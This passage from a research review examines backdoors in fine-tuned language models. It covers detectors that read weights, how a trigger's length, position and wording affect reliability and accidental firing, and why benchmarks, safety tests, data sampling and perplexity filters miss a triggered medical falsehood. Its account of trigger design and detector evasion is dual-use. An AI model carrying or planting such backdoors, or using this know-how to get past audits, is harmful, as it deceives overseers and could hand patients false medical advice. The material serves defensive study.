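The backdoor also spread to words that shared tokens with the trigger. After training on 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs activated it 96% of the time, compared with only 17% for citations of other technical standards in the same format. The model had learned to respond to "RFC" and largely ignored the format. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion weights, was trained on the same data but responded to "per", the first word of the trigger phrase. In two of three adapters, even text beginning with "perfunctory" activated the backdoor at least 85% of the time.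 An attacker may not know in advance which part of a phrase a model will learn, and a poorly chosen phrase could make the backdoor activate in ordinary use.

Lelle used this spread to build a detector. It places 21 different phrases in front of known prompt injections and records how often the adapter calls the messages harmless after each phrase. It then computes two scores, the average rate across all the phrases and the gap between the highest rate for any phrase and that average. He tested both scores on 30 poisoned adapters and 4 clean ones and measured performance by AUC, which here is the chance that a poisoned adapter scores higher than a clean one.

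Both scores had an AUC of 1.000, which means perfect separation, even when he removed the exact trigger from the list but left other RFC citations in. When he removed every RFC citation, the AUC fell to about 0.92 and the detector missed four or five of the 30 poisoned adapters. The missed adapters had all been trained on fewer than 20 poisoned examples, too few for the trigger to work reliably. A longer trigger made of common words was harder to find, because no other kind of phrase on the list activated the backdoor.

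The adapter's weights gave a second way to detect the backdoor. Lelle measured how much each adapter changed 196 weight matrices, then calculated how much the sizes of those changes varied. This statistic also reached an AUC of 1.000 in the smaller Qwen model. In the larger one it reached only about 0.65, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the random numbers used to start training affected the weights more than the poison did. The weight changes that Yang and colleagues found in poisoned medical adapters could have the same problem.

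Four clean adapters are also too few to establish a false alarm rate. Lelle set the alarm threshold at the highest score among them. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than all four and being wrongly flagged. With the same threshold, the detector correctly classified a handful of adapters for the larger Qwen model and for Llama, but only one in each group was clean.

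### Naming the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method is meant to recover the trigger from a fine-tuned model without running the model. The test models answered questions about capital cities, and the prompt often included a wrong suggestion from the user. The models learned to agree with the suggestion when the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" and to ignore it otherwise. The trigger worked almost every time, and accuracy without it stayed at about 88%.

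Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix by $\Delta W$. If the model has learned to respond specially to a particular token, the change should have an unusually strong effect on that token. The method represents each token $k$ as the vector $x_k$ that the original model would feed into a given layer, and calculates the size of $\Delta W x_k$. It averages this size over the relevant matrices in the layer to get a score $s(k)$.

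The raw scores are of little use, because all fine-tuned versions of a model tend to change in similar ways. Two unrelated clean versions had scores that correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore calculated the same scores for several clean versions and compared each token with its own normal range:

$$z(k) = \frac{s(k) - \mu(k)}{d(k)},$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $d(k)$ are the token's average score and standard deviation in comparisons between clean models. The method then names the token with the highest $z$ in any of the early layers it examines. For "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

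The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two model families. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which appeared with correct answers, so detecting phrases added to the prompts was not enough to find the trigger. The method excludes candidates with fewer than three letters, so it could never identify "cf", the trigger used by Kurita and colleagues.

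The auditor needs the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, which can be trained on a different task, but doesn't need to know what the backdoor does. Training those versions takes a modest amount of compute for the models tested, which had at most about half a billion weights. It would take far more for a model with 70 billion, and Lelle's results at 7 billion give some reason to doubt that the signal would still be there. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows how the method works can hide a backdoor from it, in some cases without weakening the backdoor.

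### Where in the network a backdoor sits

The evidence so far is mixed on whether backdoors always occupy the same part of a model, which would make detectors that read weights easier to design. Lelle looked for the important layers by running a poisoned adapter and replacing some of its internal results with those of a clean one. Replacing the outputs of the feed-forward blocks (the parts that process each token separately) in layers 18 to 21 of 28 cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%. Similar replacements in one part of the attention mechanism never brought it below 47%. The behaviour seemed to depend on feed-forward blocks in roughly layers 14 to 25. The experiment compared only one poisoned adapter with one clean one, on 30 messages.

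Khilar, by contrast, found the clearest traces in early layers. But when Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method reads, the trigger still worked 97% of the time, so those weights revealed the trigger but weren't necessary for it to work. To remove the behaviour, Khilar had to restore the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model.

The two studies differ in model, trigger and type of fine-tuning, any of which could explain the disagreement. They may also have detected different stages of the same process. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It found separate internal features for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal through the network and tracking the new language. Features that identified the trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control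 the language switch.

A backdoor's location in the model may also depend on the behaviour it triggers. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads or feed-forward layers from their models, the success rate of refusal backdoors fell from about 21% to 10% or 7%, while the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general exam. Backdoors that made the tone negative were no easier to remove than the model's general knowledge. Nobody in these studies looked for the location of a trained medical falsehood, which might be hard to separate from the model's knowledge about the drug.

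### Would a medical backdoor show the same signs?

Hughes and colleagues doubt that the backdoors they built resemble a serious threat. They argue that cheap fine-tuning damages a model so visibly that no one would deploy it. They also expect dangerous triggers to depend on a model's awareness of its situation, such as who is using it and for what, rather than on a single word.

This argument is persuasive for a large AI company that tests its models thoroughly before release, but less so for a clinic that downloads an adapter, because even a crude backdoor can work if nobody looks for it. Lelle points out that people often use adapters after little more than a quick check, and his poisoned adapters did as well as clean ones on the standard test for their task.

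The visible damage may also come from the behaviours researchers chose. Refusing harmful requests is a general behaviour, and a backdoor that interferes with it can easily weaken it elsewhere. There is no obvious reason why training a model to give a false answer about one fact, such as when to take Ostrivane, would make it easier to jailbreak or change its TruthfulQA score, but nobody in these studies tested whether it would.

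Having to know the behaviour is also a bigger obstacle in medicine. One set of harmful requests can test for almost any refusal backdoor, but an auditor looking for a medical falsehood has to ask about the right drug while also trying the right word. Asking one question about each of 1,000 drugs with every token in Qwen's vocabulary would take about 152 million questions. Lelle's detector avoids this problem because his filter has only two labels, which leaves only one possible wrong answer to count. The curvature method needs an internal signal that represents the behaviour. Researchers have found one for refusal, but there is no established signal for a false claim about a particular drug.

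Microsoft's scanner and Khilar's method are more promising here because they can search for the trigger without being given the false answer. Khilar's models gave wrong facts in fluent sentences, although the user always supplied the wrong fact. But both methods require the model's weights, which a hospital doesn't have if it uses the model through an online service. The hospital could still scan the vocabulary or try a list of phrases, but it would have to know which wrong answers to look for.

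## How the trigger's length, position and wording change the result

A trigger's length, position in the prompt and wording can each affect how reliably the backdoor works and how often it fires by accident. Researchers have tested all three properties in backdoors that flip labels, suppress refusals or leak data. They did not count false medical answers, so their percentages don't carry over directly to a backdoor that produces misinformation about a drug.

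### Length

*BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of trigger length on RoBERTa-large, a language model trained to classify short texts from only 16 examples per category. As the trigger grew from one token to six, the attack success rate tended to rise and clean accuracy barely changed. But the triggers were made of words that a clean model already associated with the attacker's label. Six such words would probably push even a model with no backdoor towards that label more than one would, so part of the rise may be unrelated to how well the model learned the trigger.

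Length made much less difference to reliability in larger models trained on many poisoned examples. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, from April 2026, describes backdoors that made software agents look up a user's stored details and send them to an outside server. Each trigger consisted of one to five ordinary words from a particular field, and the backdoor was meant to fire when all of them appeared anywhere in a query. One medical trigger was "donepezil", the name of an Alzheimer's drug, and another was the pair "memory" and "care". With 2,500 training examples per trigger, success was above 94% for every model, field and length. False activations on general queries varied far more:

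| Words in the trigger | Success on medical queries, Qwen 7B | False activations per 10,000 general queries, Qwen 7B | The same, Mistral 12B | The same, gpt-oss 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 95.9% | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 96.9% | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 97.5% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 98.1% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A one-word trigger activates falsely in Qwen on 1.2% of ordinary queries, or 120 in every 10,000, and adding a second word cuts that to 30. The changes from adding further words are too small to interpret, because 0.1% is only about five of the 5,000 queries in the test.

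Most of those 120 firings probably happened without the trigger word, since few people mention donepezil in a general query. The model had presumably learned to respond to something broader, as Lelle's backdoor spread to words that shared tokens with its trigger. Requiring a second word narrows the rule without making it exact. If each word's rule had independently fired on 1.2% of queries, both would have fired on only one or two in 10,000, far fewer than 30. But words from the same field tend to occur together. The clean examples also contained none of the trigger words, so training did little to teach the model that one word of a pair wasn't enough.

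Part of a long trigger usually works less well than the whole. Raghuram and colleagues trained a film-review backdoor into FLAN-T5-small, a Google model with 80 million weights, using the trigger phrase "tell me seriously". The full phrase worked on 99.2% of negative reviews, but "Seriously" on its own worked on only 20.9%. When they trained another model with "Seriously" as the entire trigger, it worked on 93.9%, so the word was not a weak trigger in itself.

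In *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, Cao, Cao and Chen (2023) used several lines of verse as a trigger to switch off refusals in Llama-2-7b-chat. The trigger became gradually less effective as they removed words, succeeding 96.3% of the time when complete, 86.7% with a quarter of its words missing, 63.3% with half missing and 8.3% with three-quarters missing. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with film reviews, however, a fragment of the trigger sentence worked almost as often as the whole sentence. A long trigger therefore reduces accidental firing only if the model has learned to require most of it.

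The trigger's length mattered most after further training. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models again on ordinary conversations and on harmful requests paired with refusals, none of which contained the trigger. A trigger of three random words switched off Llama's refusals 94.7% of the time before this corrective training and 42% of the time after the mildest version of it. The rate for a short phrase fell from 72.3% to 3%. Two triggers that were longer than the requests lost only a few percentage points and stayed near 90%.

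Cao and colleagues looked for the reason in the model's internal activity. When they added a short trigger to a harmful request, the activity still closely resembled that produced by the request alone, so teaching the model to refuse the request would probably disturb the backdoor too. With a long trigger, the activity looked more like that produced by the trigger alone. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by altering the activity. Their comparison also does not separate the effect of length from that of position, because the short triggers came after the request and the long ones surrounded it.

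### Position

Raghuram and colleagues tested whether a backdoor trained with its trigger in one place would fire when the trigger appeared somewhere else. They added "tell me seriously" to 181 positive film reviews and left the labels unchanged. They made four versions of the training set, with the phrase at the end of the review, at the start, after the tenth word, or at a random point. They then tested each resulting model with all four placements.

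The table gives the share of negative reviews that each model classified as positive. A model fine-tuned on clean data misclassified 9 to 10% of them.

| Position in training | Tested at the end | Tested at the start | Tested at a random point | Tested after the tenth word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99.2% | 67.9% | 35.2% | 42.1% |
| Start | 91.6% | 93.2% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Random point | 69.9% | 68.5% | 63.8% | 67.2% |
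| After the tenth word | 96.6% | 95.7% | 83.0% | 84.9% |

The backdoor trained with the phrase at the end of reviews worked almost perfectly when the phrase was there, but it fired on little more than a third of reviews when the phrase appeared at a random point. The backdoor trained with the phrase after the tenth word worked on at least 83% of reviews wherever the phrase was, and it did better with the phrase at the start or end than in its training position. A possible reason is that a model trained only with the phrase at the end can learn to respond to it only there, since no training example contradicts that narrower rule. A phrase in the middle of a review is harder to tie to an exact position.

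When each backdoor was tested with the trigger in the position used in training, random placement gave the weakest result. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that this is because a phrase inserted mid-sentence makes no sense there, and they tested the idea by moving the phrase to the next sentence boundary. Success rose from 63.8% to 97.4%, but the gain may partly reflect how short the reviews are. In a one-sentence review, the next boundary is the end of the text, where the phrase already worked well.

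Longer film reviews from another collection, IMDB, are a better test of whether interrupted sentences explain the weakness. Moving the phrase to a sentence boundary raised success on these reviews only from 16.8% to 23.1%, and it lowered success from 40.6% to 32% for the version placed after the tenth word. Interruptions therefore seem to explain only a little of the weakness.

The backdoors, all trained on short film reviews, also weakened on longer or less familiar text. On IMDB and on reviews of businesses and products, a trigger placed at the end in both training and testing worked 73 to 85% of the time. One placed at random points worked 13 to 17% of the time, compared with about 3 to 7% for a clean model. If text length is responsible, a trigger word in a long patient record could work much less often than it does in tests with short questions.

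Position may have mattered so much because the training signal was weak. The poisoned reviews were already positive, so the model could predict the attacker's answer from their other words without relying much on the phrase. By Wan and colleagues' formula, training on such examples strengthens the trigger only slightly. When Raghuram and colleagues instead relabelled 20 negative reviews as positive and put a different phrase at the end, the phrase worked on 100% of the negative reviews in all four collections. They did not repeat the full comparison of positions with relabelled reviews. Teaching a model a false answer about a drug is closer to relabelling, so the trigger's position might matter less in that case.

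These results also point to a difficulty with the vocabulary scans by Hughes and colleagues, who put each candidate word where the trigger had appeared in training. An auditor who doesn't know that position may try the right word in the wrong place. When the phrase had come at the end in training, it worked only 11% of the time at random positions in business reviews, compared with 3% in a clean model, a difference that a short test could easily miss.

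Cao and colleagues compared trigger positions in Llama-2-7b-chat after the mildest corrective training. They averaged over five styles of trigger, two made of random words and three of connected sentences. Triggers of 60 to 70 tokens still switched off refusals 65.3% of the time at the start of the request, 76% at the end and 93.7% when split between the two. Triggers of 20 to 30 tokens followed the same order at lower rates, roughly 30%, 40% and 78%. These figures measure how often the backdoor still worked after retraining, and they are little guide to a one-word trigger, which can't surround a question unless it appears twice.

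More recently, Wang, Li and colleagues (February 2026) tested the trigger's position without training the model. In *BadTemplate*, they altered chat templates, as Fogel and colleagues did, adding a hidden instruction to choose a particular label whenever a text contained "cf". In all five classification tasks they tested with Llama 3.1 70B, the trigger worked best at the end of the text, almost as well at the start and worst in the middle.

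Wang and colleagues suggest that a model detects words more easily at the beginning or end of a text. Their model was given no poisoned examples, so it could not have learned a preferred position from them. Their results resemble Raghuram's, which is some evidence that the advantage of these positions does not come only from how an attacker trains the backdoor, but it does not show how large the advantage would be in a fine-tuned medical model.

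In the same paper, Wang and colleagues found no comparable pattern for length when they repeated "cf" three, five and ten times. Clean accuracy rose on most of the tasks, but attack success showed no overall trend, rising steadily on one task and rising then falling on another.

### Wording

A rare word is not always a more reliable trigger than an ordinary one. When Raghuram and colleagues trained FLAN-T5-small with single-word triggers, the rare word "Xylophone" made the model label 84.8% of negative reviews positive, compared with 93.9% for "Seriously" and 71.4% for "Honestly". A model fine-tuned on clean data labelled 7 to 9% of the same reviews positive. Tan and colleagues found common and rare triggers about equally effective.

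Words similar in meaning to the trigger can also activate a backdoor. Raghuram and colleagues trained a model on the trigger phrase "Give your honest opinion" and then replaced "honest" with "truthful", "sincere" or "candid". The altered phrases activated the backdoor on 96% to nearly 100% of short film reviews. On product reviews, "truthful" and "sincere" still worked more than 93% of the time, and "candid" worked 67% of the time. If a medical backdoor behaved similarly, one trained on "fever" might also activate when a patient wrote "high temperature". Counting only the exact trigger would then understate how often the backdoor activates in ordinary use.

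The trigger word's rarity has a clearer effect on exposure. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (October 2026), Zhang, Guan and colleagues counted how often various words occur in three public collections of chatbot conversations. They counted by round, which is normally a user's message and the reply. The table converts some of their figures to counts per 10,000 rounds. The last column assumes that a backdoor fires on 95% of the rounds that contain its trigger, close to the success rate of single-word triggers in the agent experiments.

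| Word | Rounds containing it, per 10,000 | Accidental firings, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| the | 9,316–9,953 | 8,850–9,455 |
| explain | 527–567 | 501–539 |
| python | 96–394 | 91–375 |
| enzyme | 16–23 | 15–22 |
| dormant | 2–19 | 2–18 |
| axolotl | 0.2–0.5 | 0.2–0.4 |

If the trigger were "explain", about one exchange in 20 would produce the false behaviour. Users would soon complain, and a tester who tried 50 ordinary questions would have a better than 90% chance of seeing it. With 1,000 questions, the chance would be about 85% if the trigger were "enzyme" but only about 3% if it were "axolotl".

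These frequencies come from three collections of general conversation, none of them clinical. Users of a service that explains laboratory results would mention enzymes far more often than the table shows. "Fever", which Afane and colleagues used as a trigger for a false diagnosis, is also much more common in questions to a doctor than in general chat. If one patient question in 20 mentions it, a backdoor that fires on 95% of those would produce 475 false answers per 10,000 questions, nearly as many as "explain" would in general use.

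Background frequency accounts for only part of the exposure. Here $f$ and $s$ are again the trigger's frequency and its success rate, and $r$ is the false activation rate. In 10,000 prompts, the backdoor can be expected to fire

$$10{,}000\,\bigl[fs + (1-f)\,r\bigr]$$

times. For a word as rare as "axolotl", the first term contributes less than one firing. But if the model also misfired on 1.2% of other prompts, as Qwen did with one-word triggers, the second term would add about 120. A rare word therefore hides a backdoor only if the model has learned to ignore everything else. With several triggers in one model, the accidental firings would add up.

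A trigger can also enter a conversation without the user typing it. In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained four models to stop refusing harmful requests if the model's previous reply contained the word "dormant". An innocent question about volcanoes or bank accounts could lead a model to write the word, and the models then complied with 84 to 100% of harmful requests. A hospital that searched only its patients' messages for a suspicious word would miss this kind of trigger.

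### Why the findings differ

Results differ most clearly on placement. Raghuram's randomly placed phrase worked on 64% of reviews, while the agent backdoors succeeded more than 94% of the time with their trigger words anywhere in the query. The agent models had roughly 90 to 250 times as many weights, and each of their triggers had about 14 times as many poisoned examples. Those examples taught a new behaviour, whereas Raghuram's kept their original labels. The agent triggers also fit naturally into the query. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and the agent study did not report success by position.

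"The end" also refers to different positions in these studies. Raghuram and colleagues put the question about the review after the text, so a trigger at the end of the text came immediately before the question. In Cao's experiments the trigger came after the request, and in Wang's it came at the end of the text to be classified. If a trigger works better at the end, it could therefore be because it is close to the question or because it is among the last words the model reads. Nobody in these studies moved the question and the trigger separately to find out which. The distinction matters for a hospital system that adds its own instructions after a patient's message, because the patient's last word is then not near the end of the prompt.

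Whether a trigger word or a trigger sentence works better can depend on the kind of text, even when the models and method stay the same. In Wang's main tests on six open models and five tasks, a single trigger word succeeded more often than a trigger sentence in 17 of the 30 comparisons. The sentence did better with all six models on news articles, and the word did better with five of the six on text messages. The sentence was about watching a movie, so it may have stood out more in the news than elsewhere. A difference between words and sentences may therefore reflect the test material as much as the trigger's length.

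In the experiments that compared positions directly, a trigger at the start or end of a text worked at least as well as one in the middle. A single word was enough for a high success rate in several models. In the agent experiments, adding a second word mainly reduced false activations. Rare words were not reliably more effective than common ones, but they were less likely to appear by accident.

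## Why ordinary quality checks miss a triggered falsehood

Before a hospital uses a medical model, somebody has usually measured its accuracy, run medical benchmarks and safety tests, and asked clinicians to read some of its answers. A careful developer will also have reviewed the training data and perhaps filtered out odd text. These checks can catch a model that is bad at medicine, but they are much less likely to catch one that gives a false answer only after a particular word. If patients rarely type that word by accident, it will rarely appear in testers' questions either.

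### Held-out accuracy and benchmarks

Held-out accuracy is a model's score on examples that the developer kept out of training. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *On Trojans in Refined Language Models*, measured it for four backdoored film-review classifiers and one trained on clean data. The clean model classified 90.7% of 1,820 test reviews correctly. The backdoored models scored between 90.5% and 90.7%, a difference of at most four reviews, although adding the trigger phrase made them misclassify 64 to 99% of negative reviews.

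A backdoor can even raise a model's score on a held-out test set. Suppose 20 of a developer's 10,000 examples are poisoned, and the developer sets aside a random tenth for testing. The test set will contain about two poisoned examples with the attacker's false answer marked as correct, so the model gains a point each time it gives that answer. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, describe the same effect in two of the test sets they poisoned.

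A benchmark from an independent source avoids this problem, but it can reveal the backdoor only if its questions contain the trigger. For a word that occurs in one question in 100,000, the chance that a test of 1,273 questions contains it at least once is $1 - 0.99999^{1273}$, or about 1.3%. Even if the word does appear once and causes a wrong answer, the score falls by only 1/1,273, or 0.08 percentage points. The standard error for a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly is

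$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1{,}273}} \approx 1.1 \text{ points},$$

which matches the standard errors that Yang and colleagues reported for their medical models on MedQA. The extra wrong answer would also sit among about 250 others that have nothing to do with the backdoor.

A more common trigger word is much more likely to appear in the test, but the score may barely change. The table assumes that the trigger works 95% of the time and that the model would otherwise answer 80% of the affected questions correctly.

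| How often the word occurs | Chance that the test contains it | Expected fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 question in 100,000 | 1.3% | 0.0008 points |
| 1 question in 1,000 | 72% | 0.08 points |
| 1 question in 100 | Over 99.9% | 0.8 points |
| 1 question in 20 | Over 99.9% | 3.8 points |

A word that occurs in one question in 100 would appear about 13 times, and the expected fall in the test score would still be smaller than the standard error. Only the most common word in the table produces a fall that a tester could distinguish from chance, and this assumes that the word makes the model answer any question wrongly. If the falsehood concerns a single drug, it affects only questions that contain the word and are about that drug.

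A longer test is more likely to include the trigger word, but a tester would need about 300,000 questions for a 95% chance of including the rarest word in the table even once. Comparing the suspect model's answers with those of a clean version, question by question, would reveal smaller changes than the overall score does. But as Raghuram and colleagues point out, a defender who has a model known to be clean can use that model instead.

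A high score can also make a backdoored model more attractive. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, on poisoned data for three tasks and tested them on unmodified benchmarks. The models scored 2 to 37 points higher than models not trained on this data, and the backdoors worked at least 92% of the time. The triggers were answer formats and topics, not single words. The clean examples in the data probably account for most of the gain, but a hospital choosing the highest-scoring model could still end up with a backdoored one.

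### Safety tests and expert review

Safety tests mostly measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. A question about when to take Ostrivane is harmless, so a model that answers it falsely can still pass.

More sensitive safety checks can have the same weakness. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that examines each user's prompt as it arrives. The method starts with a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, and samples the first few words of several replies. It then adds the user's prompt to the probe, samples again and measures how much the replies change. A prompt containing the trigger switches off the refusal, so the change is large. Across eight attacks and three models, the average AUC was above 99.6%, which is close to perfect separation of prompts with and without the trigger.

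The method works because the trigger weakens refusals in general. "Plimsk" changes an answer about one drug, so there is no reason to expect it to affect the model's refusal of the probe. Yi and colleagues explain that a harmless probe would not work for the backdoors they studied, because those backdoors leave ordinary answers almost unchanged. A medical falsehood does change an ordinary answer, but the defender would need a separate probe for each fact that an attacker might have altered.

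Clinicians who read sample answers are better placed to recognise a false one. A pharmacist would know that "on an empty stomach" was wrong, but if the trigger word appears in one of every 100,000 questions, a sample of 200 ordinary questions has only a 0.2% chance of including it. The other answers are correct, so the pharmacist has good reason to trust the model.

Repeated prompting sometimes reveals a trigger that the auditor doesn't know. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested this on several open models with fine-tuned backdoors. Repeating one prompt 200 times exposed the trigger ten times in a Mistral model and never in Granite, Qwen-3, Gemma-3 or Phi-4 models. Feeding each reply back to the model as its next prompt exposed the trigger in 0 to 7% of attempts. Even a low rate can be useful, since an auditor may need to see a trigger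 only once. But the auditor still has to recognise the trigger, and a fluently written medical falsehood does little to make it recognisable.

### Reading the training data

A reviewer who reads the training data doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the poisoned question and its false answer are both on the page. The difficulty is finding them. If a reviewer reads $m$ examples chosen at random from a set of $n$, and $k$ of the set are poisoned, the chance that the sample contains at least one is approximately

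$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)^k.$$

With 20 poisoned examples, this gives:

| Examples reviewed | Training set of 10,000 | Training set of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 18% |

If an attack needs about the same number of poisoned examples in a larger dataset, as Souly and colleagues found, a review of fixed size becomes less likely to find one as the developer adds data. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of 20 poisoned examples, a reviewer must read about 14% of the dataset, which is 1,400 examples out of 10,000 or 14,000 out of 100,000. At two minutes per example, the larger review would take about 470 hours.

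Those are the chances that the sample contains a poisoned example, which the reviewer still has to notice. Gibberish is obviously wrong, but a reviewer who doesn't know how patients should take Ostrivane has to look it up to spot a false instruction. If the reviewer recognises only one poisoned example in ten, reading 1,000 of the 10,000 examples gives an 18% chance of catching any, compared with 88% if the reviewer recognises every one.

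A reviewer who catches a poisoned example may take it for an honest mistake. Suppose that 1% of the clean answers contain ordinary errors. A sample of 1,000 would then include about ten of these and two poisoned examples. If the reviewer corrects all twelve and moves on, 18 poisoned examples remain, which may be enough for the backdoor to work. The sign of an attack is the same strange word appearing with the same false answer in more than one example. A sample of 1,000 has about a 61% chance of containing at least two poisoned examples, while a sample of 100 has less than a 2% chance.

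A language model can read far more examples than a person, but it may miss a trigger that sounds natural. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to identify poisoned prompts in a product-recommendation task. It detected nearly all of those with crude triggers, 40 to 70% of those with subtler ones, and only 5 to 8% of those that read naturally. They give no false alarm rate, so the higher figures are hard to judge. In a brief test on medical misinformation, the attack succeeded 86.5% of the time with 100 poisoned examples and 98.2% with 200. These are the most direct figures available for a triggered medical falsehood, but the paper gives no matching rate for prompts without the trigger.

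### Filters for odd words

A perplexity filter looks for words that don't belong in a sentence. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, introduced the best-known one, designed to clean a prompt before it reaches a backdoored model. A separate language model, GPT-2, calculates the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole sentence. The filter then deletes each word in turn and calculates the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains. The word's suspicion score is

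$$f_i = p_0 - p_i.$$

The filter scores each word by how much deleting it lowers the sentence's perplexity, and removes every word that scores above a threshold. An out-of-place word, such as "cf" in "I really love cf this 3D movie", scores high because it makes the sentence harder to predict.

Qi and colleagues tested the filter on film reviews with a BERT model whose backdoor responded to rare words. The filter found 76% of the trigger words, and 56% of the words it removed from poisoned reviews were triggers. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 38%. The filter also removed at least one ordinary word from about 29% of clean reviews, but accuracy dropped by only about one point, since a film review's sentiment is usually still clear with a word missing.

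The filter might also remove drug names from medical questions, because most of the ordinary words it removed were rare, and drug names are rare words. Suppose a question about Ostrivane has a perplexity of 300, which falls to 120 without "plimsk" and to 180 without "Ostrivane". Each word's score is the drop in perplexity when it is removed, so "plimsk" scores 180 and "Ostrivane" scores 120. A threshold of 100 would remove both, and the question would no longer name a drug. The hospital could exempt known drug names, but then a drug name used as a trigger would pass.

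Common words pass the filter when they fit the sentence. But when Qi and colleagues inserted common words at random places in news articles, the filter cut the attack success rate from 100% to about 13%. Afane and colleagues ran the same filter against their "fever" backdoor, and the trigger still worked 51 to 73% of the time on the three models, compared with 69 to 96% without the filter. In one of their tests with rare words, the filter cut success from 100% to 4.6%.

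Developers can also use perplexity to screen whole training examples, assuming that poisoned text reads strangely. Wu and colleagues tried this on their formats and topics, allowing the filter to flag up to 5% of the clean examples by mistake. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task and none in the other two. Flagging 5% of the examples at random would have caught more, because the poisoned examples in all three tasks were more predictable than the clean ones.

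The same researchers tried removing the examples with the highest training loss, another established method. After two passes through the data, nearly every poisoned example had a lower loss than the clean ones, so this filter also removed the wrong examples. The attacker's rule was easier to learn than the real task, which agrees with the account of backdoors as shortcuts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that removing the lowest-loss examples instead might help, but many honest examples are easy to learn too. These datasets were also 2 to 10% poisoned, and a few dozen examples about a drug might not stand out as clearly.

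### Filters for suspicious patterns

Instead of asking whether a word is odd, a filter can ask whether it appears too often beside one answer. For each word $w$ and each possible target label $t$, the defence in Raghuram and colleagues' 2024 paper calculates

$$\text{LLR}(w; t) = \log \frac{P(w \mid y = t)}{P(w \mid y \neq t)},$$

where the probabilities are the word's frequencies in training examples with and without that label. The trigger "seriously" appeared 185 times in positive reviews and 11 times in negative ones. Its score of 2.71 was the highest of any word, ahead of "powerful" at 2.34.

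Ordinary words of praise also appear mostly in positive reviews, so the method then adds each of the most suspicious words to negative reviews. Adding "seriously" changed the model's classification of 91% of them, compared with 54% for "powerful" and about 1% for "portrait". This clearly identified "seriously" as the trigger, but about 180 poisoned reviews contained it. Raghuram and colleagues' attacks with false labels needed only 17 to 20 examples, and they did not test the defence against those attacks. They expect it to work with a lower threshold, which would leave many more words to check.

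Medical questions and answers are harder to filter because they have no short list of labels, so the filter would have to group similar answers before it could count anything. Even then, "plimsk" would appear only beside "on an empty stomach", just as the name of an honestly described drug may appear only beside its correct instructions. A medical model is supposed to learn such strong links between particular words and answers.

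Newer filters examine how each example affects the model during training. *GradSentry* (2026) uses gradients, the directions in which each example pushes the weights, and measures how concentrated they are. On three question-answering datasets with no poison, it kept more than 99% of the examples, while two older filters discarded considerably more on several datasets. Even a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 100 clean examples in a set of 10,000. If the set also contained 20 poisoned examples and the filter caught them all, only one in six flagged examples would be poisoned, but a person could read all 120 in an afternoon.

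A company that lets customers fine-tune its models has to judge whole training jobs. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that reads the dataset and then questions the fine-tuned model about anything suspicious. An agent that noticed "plimsk" in the data could test the word directly. The agent detected half of the harmful jobs with a 1% false alarm rate, but attackers could still often evade it, according to the paper. At those rates, if one job in 1,000 were harmful, only about one alarm in 21 would be genuine.

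### Comparing answers with and without a word

The most direct test for a trigger is to change one word and see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. *WeDef* (2022) describes an early version, based on work by Kurita and colleagues, that inserts one word at a time into 100 clean texts and flags any word that flips more than 90% of the labels. For a training set with 20,000 different words, this takes 2 million runs of the model. Like the vocabulary scans, the test requires a lot of computation when the answers are long, and it works only if the texts include questions about the drug the falsehood concerns.

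Afane and colleagues reduced the cost by deleting words from the training examples instead. Their defence trains a small temporary model and measures how much each word contributes to the attacker's target label $c$ in an example $x$:

$$S(w, x, c) = f(x)_c - f(x \setminus w)_c.$$

Here $f(x)_c$ is the model's score for that label, and $x \setminus w$ is the example without the word. The method averages $S$ over all examples that contain the word and have the target label, then discards the examples containing the most influential words. This added 19 to 32% to the training time of small classifiers. The "fever" trigger then worked 25 to 31% of the time, much less often than after the perplexity filter but still far too often for a diagnostic tool. In seven small chatbots, the success rate of the attack that promoted a provider fell from 31–100% to 0–52%.

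The defence requires a developer to specify the target label. The developer can test each of 22 possible diagnoses in turn, but not every false answer a model could write in free text.

A hospital could run the comparison whenever a patient asks a question. The system would answer the full question, then answer it again with each word deleted in turn. A 20-word question would need 21 answers, plus some way to decide whether they differed in substance. If deleting "plimsk" changed the advice from "on an empty stomach" to "with food", the system could withhold both answers and refer the question to a pharmacist.

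The check works best for words that should make no medical difference. Deleting "pregnant", "not" or the name of a drug should change the answer, and deleting "fever" might too. An answer may also depend on a word that nobody planted, as Hughes and colleagues found when unrelated tokens switched off refusals. This matters less for protecting patients, because advice that depends on a medically irrelevant word is unreliable whatever the cause.

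### Checking the claims in an answer

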